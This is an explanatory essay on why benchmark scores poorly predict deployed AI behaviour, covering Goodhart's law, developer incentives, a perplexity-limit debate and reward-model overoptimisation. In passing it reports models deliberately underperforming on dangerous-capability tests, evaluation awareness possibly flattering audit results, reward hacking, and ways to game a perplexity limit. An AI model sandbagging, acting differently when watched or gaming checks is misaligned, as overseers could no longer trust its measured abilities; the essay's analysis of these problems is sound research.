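# How shared benchmarks weaken the inference from AI test results to deployed behaviour

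## Benchmarks as proxies for deployed behaviour

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, photographs to label, or software faults to repair. A grader (a program, a person or another model) decides which of the model's answers pass, and the share that passes is the score. Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark of office tasks, and a company thinking of buying access to the model therefore expects it to do about 80% of the company's own office work properly.

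A company that expects a model's benchmark score to predict how well it will do office work is making several assumptions. The tasks in the benchmark have to resemble the company's work. The grader has to reward what the company's staff would value in an answer. The model has to behave on the job as it did in the test. And the score must not have been the goal of training, since a developer can raise a score without improving the model's office work.

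All of these fail at least some of the time. On resemblance, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical studies, repeats the complaint that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. It also describes a comparison of clinicians' stated needs from AI with the coverage of existing clinical benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks missed those needs, and none covered the tasks clinicians wanted most urgently.

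Benchmark data can also differ from deployment in ways that are easy to overlook. One image classifier in the same review detected collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy, but many of the positive images showed a chest drain, which treats a collapsed lung and so is absent in patients who still need the diagnosis. The classifier had learned to spot the drain, and its performance dropped by over 20% when researchers removed those images from the training data.

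Graders' errors are harder to notice. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of sycophancy, where a chat model puts agreement with the user ahead of the truth. A grader who likes agreement will pass such answers, and the company that acts on them suffers for it later. A model may also behave differently in a test than in deployment because it recognises that it is probably being tested (evaluation awareness). It can even do badly on purpose. In a 2024 experiment that Eriksson and colleagues cite, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, and the models did so while keeping up their scores on harmless ones.

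A benchmark score is a proxy, something people measure in place of what they want to know because that is hard to measure. The target quality is the ability or behaviour in real use that the proxy is meant to indicate. The deployment distribution is the mix of tasks, inputs and working conditions in real use, weighted by how often each occurs. Transfer is the degree to which a test result predicts what the model does in deployment.

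Nguyen explains that evaluators use a sample of inputs as a proxy because nobody can test a model on every input it might receive. In practice, people often draw broader conclusions than the sample supports. ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, covers a limited list of categories, but researchers still took a high score on it as a sign that a model could handle images in general.

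### Level, ranking and direction of change

How far the buyer can rely on the test depends on what the buyer wants to infer from it. In an invented example, a benchmark contains three routine tasks for every hard one, while the company's work contains three hard tasks for every routine one. Nobody has cheated, the grader makes no mistakes, and each model does exactly as well on each type of task at work as it did in the test.

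| Model | Routine tasks passed | Hard tasks passed | Benchmark score | Success in the company's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 76% | 72% | 75% | 73% |
| A, next version | 95% | 45% | 82.5% | 57.5% |

The level of a score transfers if the model succeeds at the same rate in deployment, but model A scores 80% on the benchmark and succeeds 60% of the time in deployment. The ranking of models transfers if the model that scores higher also performs better in deployment, but model B scores lower than A and performs better. The direction of change transfers if a new version that scores higher also performs better in deployment, but A's new version gains two and a half points on the benchmark and loses two and a half in deployment. A different mix of tasks was enough to cause all three failures.

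Real benchmarks have mostly predicted rankings better than this, but accuracy levels about as badly. Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate* that when Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed almost the same. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt collects more such evidence in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Rankings on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, largely agree with rankings on ImageNet. Researchers also built a dataset named ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

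This evidence is good but easy to overextend, because all of these comparisons are between tests, and a new set of photographs is still very different from a deployment. Koyejo calls the ImageNet result "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks". Hardt himself thinks the stability has weakened for language models, for two reasons. First, developers train them on huge, barely curated crawls of the web, so some models are better prepared for a given test than others, and a worse model may score higher simply because of that preparation. Second, language model benchmarks tend to combine many tasks into one overall ranking, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change which of the strong ones comes first.

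Comparing a model with its successor is also a ranking, but it can be safer or riskier than ranking unrelated models. If a benchmark overstates both versions' performance by the same amount, the comparison is safer because the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. However, the developer usually knew the old version's score while training the new one and may have worked on exactly the weaknesses the benchmark exposed, which makes the comparison riskier. Whether the model also improved at its other work has to be established separately in each case.

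A developer choosing between two training methods only needs to know which will perform better in deployment, but the buyer at the start of this section needs to know how well a system will perform, as does a regulator deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Koyejo describes this difference with two old terms from programme evaluation. Formative evaluation guides improvement, while summative evaluation judges whether the finished product works. He cites interviews in which practitioners everywhere used benchmarks to compare models, but those in product and policy work often found the same benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions. A developer who misreads a formative result wastes a training cycle, whereas a summative mistake usually harms users who had no part in the measurement. A product team can at least run a pilot before it commits, but a regulator often can't.

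### Goodhart's law

Making a score the goal of training creates a problem known as Goodhart's law, a term that comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each bank tended to target the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

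Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England according to Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*, commented on this at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year. His law was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that he meant the remark as a humorous throwaway line and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis. He also grants that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened the relationships somewhat anyway.

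AI researchers usually quote a later version of Goodhart's law, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is much stronger than Goodhart's version, which described only a tendency in statistical relationships. Benchmarks are certainly targets, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls them the rulers of AI in both senses of the word. If Strathern's version were literally true, ImageNet should have become useless soon after companies began competing over it, but by Hardt's account it reliably supported improvements for nearly a decade.

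Neither wording of Goodhart's law specifies how far, how fast or by what route a measure will decay. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish at least four mechanisms that share the name, and it matters which one is at work. Someone who picks the top scorer out of fifty similar models will tend to pick a lucky one, and running that model through the test again will expose the luck. Retesting will not reveal that a model was coached on the test questions.

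Goodhart's law also isn't enough to determine whether optimising a proxy does harm in a given case. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, describe attempts to formalise the difference between cases where optimising a proxy serves the intended goal and cases where it damages that goal. Goodhart himself returned to the subject decades later in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models a predictor fitted to honest data before the people it judges start to manipulate their inputs at a known cost. The size of the resulting bias depends on that cost and on how the designer fitted the predictor. For some kinds of cost, the designer can remove the problem entirely by accounting for manipulation when choosing the predictor.

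### Why agreement between tests persuades, and when it should

A buyer who distrusts one benchmark score can check others. If ten benchmarks from ten research groups all rank the same model first, it seems unlikely that all ten are wrong. This reasoning holds as long as the benchmarks' errors are independent, because independent errors would push the results in different directions and would rarely favour the same model by chance.

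Suppose ten witnesses tell an investigator that the mayor was at the harbour on Tuesday night. The investigator has a very strong case if each of them saw him there, but only one report if they all read it in the same newspaper, since any mistake by the journalist would be repeated in all ten accounts. Wittgenstein used nearly the same example, which *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* summarises as buying several copies of one newspaper to confirm a headline.

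In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier model a reliable source as one that reports the truth, and an unreliable source as one that gives the same answer whatever the truth is. In the simplest case of their model, a source has an 80% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source has an even chance of being one that always says "yes". Suppose a source is asked whether the mayor was at the harbour. The chance of a "yes" is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 if he was there and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if he was not, so one "yes" multiplies the odds that he was there by nine. If ten independent witnesses say "yes", the odds are multiplied by nine to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion, but if ten people repeat what they read in the same newspaper, the odds are multiplied only by nine, because all ten answers come from one source.

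Independence here means that the sources' errors are independent. Good witnesses to the same event will agree with each other, which does not count against them. Claveau and Grenier count evidence as varied in this sense when the sources do not share most of the reasons why any one of them might be unreliable. Sources can share more or fewer of these reasons. When the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, a second group, ICARUS, could check the result with its own detector but used the same beam from CERN, so it could catch a fault in OPERA's detector but was much less likely to catch one in the beam.

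Evidence can also be varied in the sense that its sources report on different aspects of the question, as when benchmarks cover many kinds of task. Claveau and Grenier prove that this kind of variety sometimes does not help. Their formulas suggest why. Suppose one grader of doubtful quality marks everything, and the tasks are so hard that even an able model would probably fail each of them. Passes on two different tasks then point more strongly to a lenient grader than two passes on the same task would, and they can be weaker evidence that the model is able. By contrast, replacing a fully shared source of error with fully independent ones strengthened the evidence under every setting of the formal model. A buyer with ten benchmarks should probably care more about who built and graded them than about how many subjects they cover.

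AI researchers can partly check benchmarks by testing for convergent validity, which means that benchmarks meant to measure the same skill should rank models in a similar order. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes this as an assumption that often goes untested, and its comparisons found some large divergences, including reversed rankings. When two benchmarks reverse each other's rankings, at least one of them must be a poor guide to the skill. Agreement is harder to interpret. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, warns that a single dominant dimension of general ability may drive scores on many of them, whatever each is meant to measure. A buyer could accept that, since general ability is presumably useful in an office. But two benchmarks will also agree if they took their tasks from the same source, rely on the same grader, or share a format that developers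 trained for, and a high correlation doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Adding more benchmarks with the same fault averages out only the errors specific to each test, not the error they share.

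## Why developers aim at the same benchmarks

Most people who rely on benchmark scores can't test models thoroughly themselves. A company can run a pilot, but it needs a way to choose which models to pilot, and published scores are the obvious one. Journalists have even less time for testing. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and less than an hour later *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported record scores on outside benchmarks and a 20% price cut.

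Investors and research funders mostly can't judge the work directly either. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), a critique of benchmark culture, credits shared tests with making progress clear to funders. Scores also inform the laboratories' own safety decisions. According to unofficial notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's safety-policy evaluations use an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Regulators have so far relied more on the amount of computation used in training, although that measure now has problems too.

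All these readers want to compare models, so a score of 62% is almost useless to a buyer unless rivals have reported scores on the same test. A developer therefore gains more from publishing results on the tests its rivals already use than from publishing results on a better test that no one else uses. Each developer that does this makes the popular tests more useful to readers and harder for the next developer to leave out.

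Google's launch table for Gemini 3 showed the model ahead of its rivals on nineteen benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes such tables as commonplace. Nineteen tests are few compared with everything people do with a general-purpose model. Academic work is similarly concentrated. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found that machine learning research communities were settling on fewer and fewer datasets, and that datasets from only twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses in papers.

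Developers also tend to abandon a benchmark together. When MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, came out in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. By 2025, GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2%, and AI companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A test on which every strong model gets about 90% is no use for telling them apart. Developers have replaced coding benchmarks in a similar way.

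Large budgets reinforce developers' focus on the same benchmarks, because a laboratory can start spending money on an existing test immediately. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) remarks that raising scores is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer idea of how to do it than anyone has of how to create meaningful new benchmarks.

### What common benchmarks are good for

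According to Lotfi and colleagues, AI research from the 1950s to the late 1980s had competing theories of intelligence but no shared way to settle disputes between them, which contributed to repeated cycles of hype and disappointment. Funders, most notably the American defence research agency DARPA, then began to organise work around shared datasets, held-out test data and automatic scoring. This let groups that disagreed about what intelligence was compare their systems by counting errors on the same data.

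Shared benchmarks also discourage vague claims. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. An engineer may well find this more informative than another exam score, but a buyer can't tell from it whether a rival's model would have managed the same, or how many other projects failed. A benchmark score is calculated over a fixed set of tasks, so it reflects failures as well as successes. A developer can still leave out a benchmark on which its model did badly, but if every rival reports that benchmark, readers will notice the omission.

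The statistician David Donoho argues that shared data, shared code and open competition speed up research by letting researchers build on each other's work with very little effort. Lotfi and colleagues accept this, but also quote Benjamin Recht's reply, which compares machine learning practice to a huge genetic algorithm that settles on goals where incremental improvement is possible and ignores the rest.

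### Rewarding one task out of two

Economists' standard model of what happens to the ignored goals comes from a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. An employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them, and the worker has limited effort to divide among them. Paying more for measured tasks then draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a flat wage can be the employer's best choice in such a case, even when the employer can measure one of the tasks perfectly.

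Suppose an AI developer has 10 units of effort to divide between task A, which a benchmark measures, and task B, which no benchmark measures. A might be answering self-contained questions, and B might be admitting when the available documents don't answer a question. If the developer puts *a* units into A and *b* units into B, the benchmark score is √a and the value to users is √a + √b, so effort on either task has diminishing returns.

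| Effort on A | Effort on B | Benchmark score | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

An even split is best for users, but a developer that cares only about its score will put all 10 units into A. This raises the score by 41% and lowers the value to users by 29%.

Most of that damage comes from the last units moved from B to A. Moving the first unit raises the score by almost 10% and lowers user value by about half a percent. Moving the last one adds 0.16 to the score and lowers user value from 4.00 to 3.16. Some extra attention to benchmarks is nearly harmless in this model, but a developer paid only for its score has no reason to stop there.

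Real developers do have some reason to work on B, because customers eventually notice when a product is bad at it. Suppose the developer's payoff is √a + ½√b, so that B counts half as much to the developer as to users. The developer does best when the last bit of effort brings the same payoff on either task, which happens when b is a quarter of a. That gives the 8–2 split in the table, and users lose only 5%. So the size of the problem depends heavily on how well buyers can observe what benchmarks miss.

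The example also assumes that work on A does not improve B. If half of every unit spent on A also counted towards B, putting everything into A would be best for users too, worth 5.40 to them compared with 4.97 for an even split. Whether AI training works like this is an open question, and Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers raise them all at once only because customers want them all and the companies can afford it.

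Benchmark scores look much the same whether models improve broadly or only at the abilities developers specifically train (the contingent picture). Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent picture in Anthropic's models up to 2025, which were unusually good at agentic tasks (multi-step work with software tools) but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers heavy spending on specialised training data a stronger sign, though that spending could still produce broad improvements. If the contingent picture is right, abilities that no benchmark measures will improve only when someone pays for them separately.

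In Holmström and Milgrom's model, an employer can keep workers from neglecting unmeasured tasks by weakening the reward for measured ones. Nobody can do that for AI models, because the reward for a high benchmark score comes from thousands of buyers, investors and reporters acting separately. An evaluator can change its tests, which starts a game between evaluator and developer, but it can't make a record score less newsworthy.

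### Why comparing developers does not reveal the loss

A buyer cannot detect the neglect of B by comparing developers who all neglect it. Suppose three developers have 8, 10 and 12 units of effort, and all put everything into A because they face the same reward. Their scores are 2.83, 3.16 and 3.46, and the value to users is the same three numbers. The scores rank the products correctly, but each developer delivers 29% less value than it could have. With a total effort of E, users get √E when all of it goes into A and √(2E) when the developer splits it evenly between A and B, so the proportional loss is the same however large the developer is. The comparison doesn't reveal this loss because none of the three developers split its effort.

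If a fourth developer has 10 units and splits them evenly, its product is worth 4.47 to users, far more than any other developer's, but scores only 2.24. It comes last, behind a rival with fewer resources, so anyone who shortlists models by score will drop it before trying it.

Something like this may have happened in machine translation. Lotfi and colleagues point out that neural approaches existed by 1997, but that statistical methods dominated for many years after, partly because the benchmarks and engineering tools of the time suited them better. A new approach had to match the results of years of tuning before it looked competitive. It is hard to establish how much of the delay the benchmarks caused, since neural translation also needed data and computing power that did not yet exist. Lotfi and colleagues also acknowledge that benchmarks did eventually show neural translation to be better.

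### The perplexity debate

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began arguing in public about a shared measure with a different purpose, deciding when developers should slow down. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on the limits together and could pass each one only with proof of adequate safeguards. The essay favours perplexity as the measure, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

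OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November and published OpenAI's own figures as a first step. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. The evaluator takes the probability *p* that the model gave to each piece of a test text, given the text before it. The average of −log *p* is the loss, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were guessing among four equally likely continuations, so lower is better.

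*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the fullest account of the dispute. It reports Pachocki's view that perplexity is attractive because it summarises broad ability in one number, does not hit a ceiling as easily as ordinary benchmarks, and is available before the riskier later stages of training begin. The main existing alternative, training compute, is also failing. State laws in California and New York set the threshold for regulating frontier models at 10²⁶ training operations, but Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than that.

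Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One drawback is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Kaplan compared the pretraining loss of several older OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

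| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had listed advances outside pretraining as one of the challenges for his proposal.

Kaplan's next objection is that perplexity is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would tempt developers to make their models look worse than they are, whereas a launch table tempts them to make their models look better. According to 机器之心, he describes several ways to worsen the measured loss without weakening the finished model, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by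 doing this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the cruder example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to every Z in the test text.

They still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates it. Auditors who read the training code would probably catch the crude tricks, and a number is harder to fudge than a promise to write a convincing safety case. A third party could also assemble the common test text that the comparison needs. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) warns that scores from different developers are currently hard to compare, because they depend on the data and on how each developer splits text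 into pieces, but it considers the trend within one family of models useful.

The remaining objection, a version of Holmström and Milgrom's problem, is that developers will move their effort to reinforcement learning if a limit applies only to pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan considers reinforcement learning the more dangerous route. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents of misbehaviour.

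Kaplan also compared four models that went into the later stages of training together. In an automated audit, the score for misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model got larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan admits that this evidence is thin. Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness of the four, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the audit. OpenAI, however, found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan responds that the monitoring models will improve as well.

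Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, including the capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The index has a clear advantage as the basis for a limit because a developer that wanted to look weaker on it would have to sell a worse product or lie, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie than an odd choice of learning rate. But the index is an average of benchmarks, many of which are public tests that developers already compete on.

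## What optimisation does to one proxy and to many with a shared error

An average over many benchmarks is usually a better guide than any one of them, but how much better depends on what makes the individual scores wrong. A small statistical model can quantify this, and the easiest case to start with is a single test.

We can write a model's score as X = V + E, where V is its target quality and E is error. The error includes anything that changes the score without changing the quality, such as a lucky guess or a lenient grader. We assume that V and E are independent and that each is normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, across the models a buyer might choose from. A model with V = 1 is therefore one standard deviation better than average.

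Suppose a model scores 2, so V and E add up to 2. Because V and E have the same distribution, each has an expected value of 1 given that score. In general, the expected V of a model scoring X is X/2. If V and E have different variances, the expected values divide the score in proportion to those variances, and the expected V is X × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

Now suppose the buyer tests ten models and picks the top scorer. The highest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.539 on average. Scores here have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is 1.414 and the winner's expected score is 1.539 × 1.414 = 2.18. Half of that, 1.09, is quality and the rest is error. On a fresh version of the test, with new errors, the same model would score 1.09 on average.

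| Models compared | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

As more models are compared, the gap between the winner's score and its quality widens, but its quality also keeps rising. Searching further therefore still helps a buyer find a good model, though anyone who takes a score of 4.58 at face value will greatly overestimate the model's quality. Halving every score corrects this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form of Goodhart's law as the easiest to overcome, because Bayes' theorem supplies the correction.

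Ranking the top models is harder than identifying them. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all models but only 0.38 among the top tenth by score, because those models have similar scores but still differ a lot in luck.

### Picking a lucky model and coaching one

So far the buyer has only chosen among models that already existed. A developer can also change E, for instance by training a model on the exact answer format that a test uses. With two models from the same population as before, if neither developer does this, the higher scorer averages 0.80 on the test and 0.40 in quality. If one developer adds 1 to its model's error, that model wins 69% of the time instead of half. The winner's average score rises to 1.40, and its average quality falls to 0.35.

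If the other developer does the same, the winner's quality returns to 0.40 and the winning score reaches 1.80. Both developers have paid for coaching, and the buyer is no better off than at the start.

Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy separates these cases. Picking the top scorer produces regressional Goodhart, where selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. They regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. In causal Goodhart, somebody intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal. Their plainest example, which they call metric manipulation, is a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which alters only the measure.

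Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. In the usual story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Benchmark scores also attract rewards, and a developer who raises E alone to get them is manipulating the metric, so coaching has an adversarial motive but works through the causal form of Goodhart.

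Halving the score corrects for luck because the buyer knows that E averages zero across models and knows how much it varies. It doesn't correct for coaching, because once some developers have pushed E upwards, the buyer doesn't know how far they pushed it or for which models.

The remaining type, extremal Goodhart, occurs when optimisation takes a system into a region where nobody has checked how the measure relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they can tolerate. This fault would mislead someone looking for the windiest place on Earth, though someone choosing among ordinary days would never notice it.

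### Reward models and the point where quality falls

The most careful measurements of how proxies behave under continued optimisation come from studies of reward models. A reward model predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use its ratings to train or steer a language model. Like a benchmark, it is a proxy, but researchers can control exactly how hard they optimise against it.

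The classic experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated the ratings of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth (the "gold" rating). They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those ratings, and then optimised language models against these smaller proxies. The proxy rating kept rising, while the gold rating rose at first and then fell.

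To measure the amount of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, the change in the gold rating closely followed one of two curves:

- *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-n sampling, where the model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one
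- *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning

The constant α sets how quickly the gold rating improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off. For best-of-n, the gold rating peaks at *d* = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it would peak at about 150 sampled answers and fall back to its starting value at 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

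In the normal model above, a higher score always means a higher expected quality, which can explain why the gold rating lags behind the proxy but not why it falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model learns to favour length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, past the point where extra length helps. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which fits this explanation if they extrapolate better.

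Noise can also cause a fall without any such change of regime, if very large errors are common enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same sum of goal and independent error but vary the distributions. Among the top scorers, the correlation between measure and goal fades extremely slowly when errors are normal, but turns negative when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Beyond some point, a record score is more likely to come from an ordinary candidate with an enormous error than from an excellent candidate, so stricter selection makes the result worse. For errors like these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that even a measure correlated at 0.99 with the goal may be unsafe for picking out fewer than the top 14%.

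Later work has found the same rise and fall in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted the results from these methods, with half the error of a quadratic alternative. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the pattern remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

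How far a proxy can usefully be optimised depends partly on the data used to train it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Here M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K passes about log M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and may do harm.

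Collecting more data helps slowly. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, but √log M rose only from 2.5 to 3.6. They liken the problem to choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons, which is nearly what the buyer with ten models has to do. √log M fits their results well, though plain log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward models.

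A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is itself a kind of benchmark score, and it can be a poor guide to how well the judge trains other models. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, then used the judges to train writers. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that gave only a verdict produced the better writer, according to a larger gold judge. One writer trained by a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By that stage, a writer trained by an off-the-shelf version of the same judge, which had not been trained for the task, had reached 542.

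The gold judge in this comparison comes from the same model family as the judges that came out ahead and, like them, gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may share some of their errors. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Gao and colleagues faced a similar problem, since their gold model was a reward model too. They warned that their results might not carry over to real settings, partly because reward models correlate substantially with each other.

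These experiments apply much more optimisation pressure than ordinary use of a benchmark does. A developer who runs a public test a few dozen times and keeps the best-scoring version is in a position similar to that of the buyer in the first table. Building thousands of practice tasks with the same grader and training on them is closer to what Gao and colleagues did in their reinforcement learning runs.

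### Ten tests that share an error

Several tests can share part of their error. Let the score on test *j* be Xⱼ = V + C + eⱼ, where C is the error common to all the tests and eⱼ is the error specific to test *j*. The shared error might come from a grader that all the tests use, or from practice in a question format they have in common. Let V have variance 1, and let C and each eⱼ have variance 0.5, all independent. Each test then has a total error variance of 1, as before.

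Averaging *k* tests leaves V and C untouched and shrinks the variance of the separate errors to 0.5/*k*. The average score therefore has a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5/*k*. Its covariance with V is 1, since V is the only part the two have in common. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the slope of V on the average score, which is how far the buyer should raise the estimate of quality for each extra point:

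slope = 1 / (1.5 + 0.5/*k*)

If the errors had the same total size but were fully independent, the slope would be 1 / (1 + 1/*k*).

| Number of tests | Slope with the shared error | Slope with independent errors | Effective number of tests with the shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.571 | 0.667 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.833 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.645 | 0.909 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 0.664 | 0.990 | 1.98 |
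| No limit | 0.667 | 1.000 | 2 |

Two tests with independent errors give a slope of 0.667, and no number of tests with the shared error can beat that.

The effective number of tests, in the last column, is the number of tests with independent errors that would be as informative as the given set. Suppose each of *k* errors has variance σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ. Their sum has variance *k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ², so their average has variance σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*. The average of *m* independent errors has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

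*m* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

In the example, each test's total error is C + eⱼ, with variance 1. Any two tests share C, which contributes 0.5 of that variance, so ρ = 0.5. Ten tests therefore count as 10/5.5 = 1.82 independent tests. As the number of tests *k* grows, this count approaches 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Even at ρ = 0.1, ten tests count as only about five.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, on 1,000 items that each had labels from 100 people. Kohli compared every verdict with the human majority and found an average correlation of 0.391 between the judges' errors. The nine judges therefore counted as 2.18 independent judges, and at that correlation no panel, however large, could count as more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 items,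 where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time.

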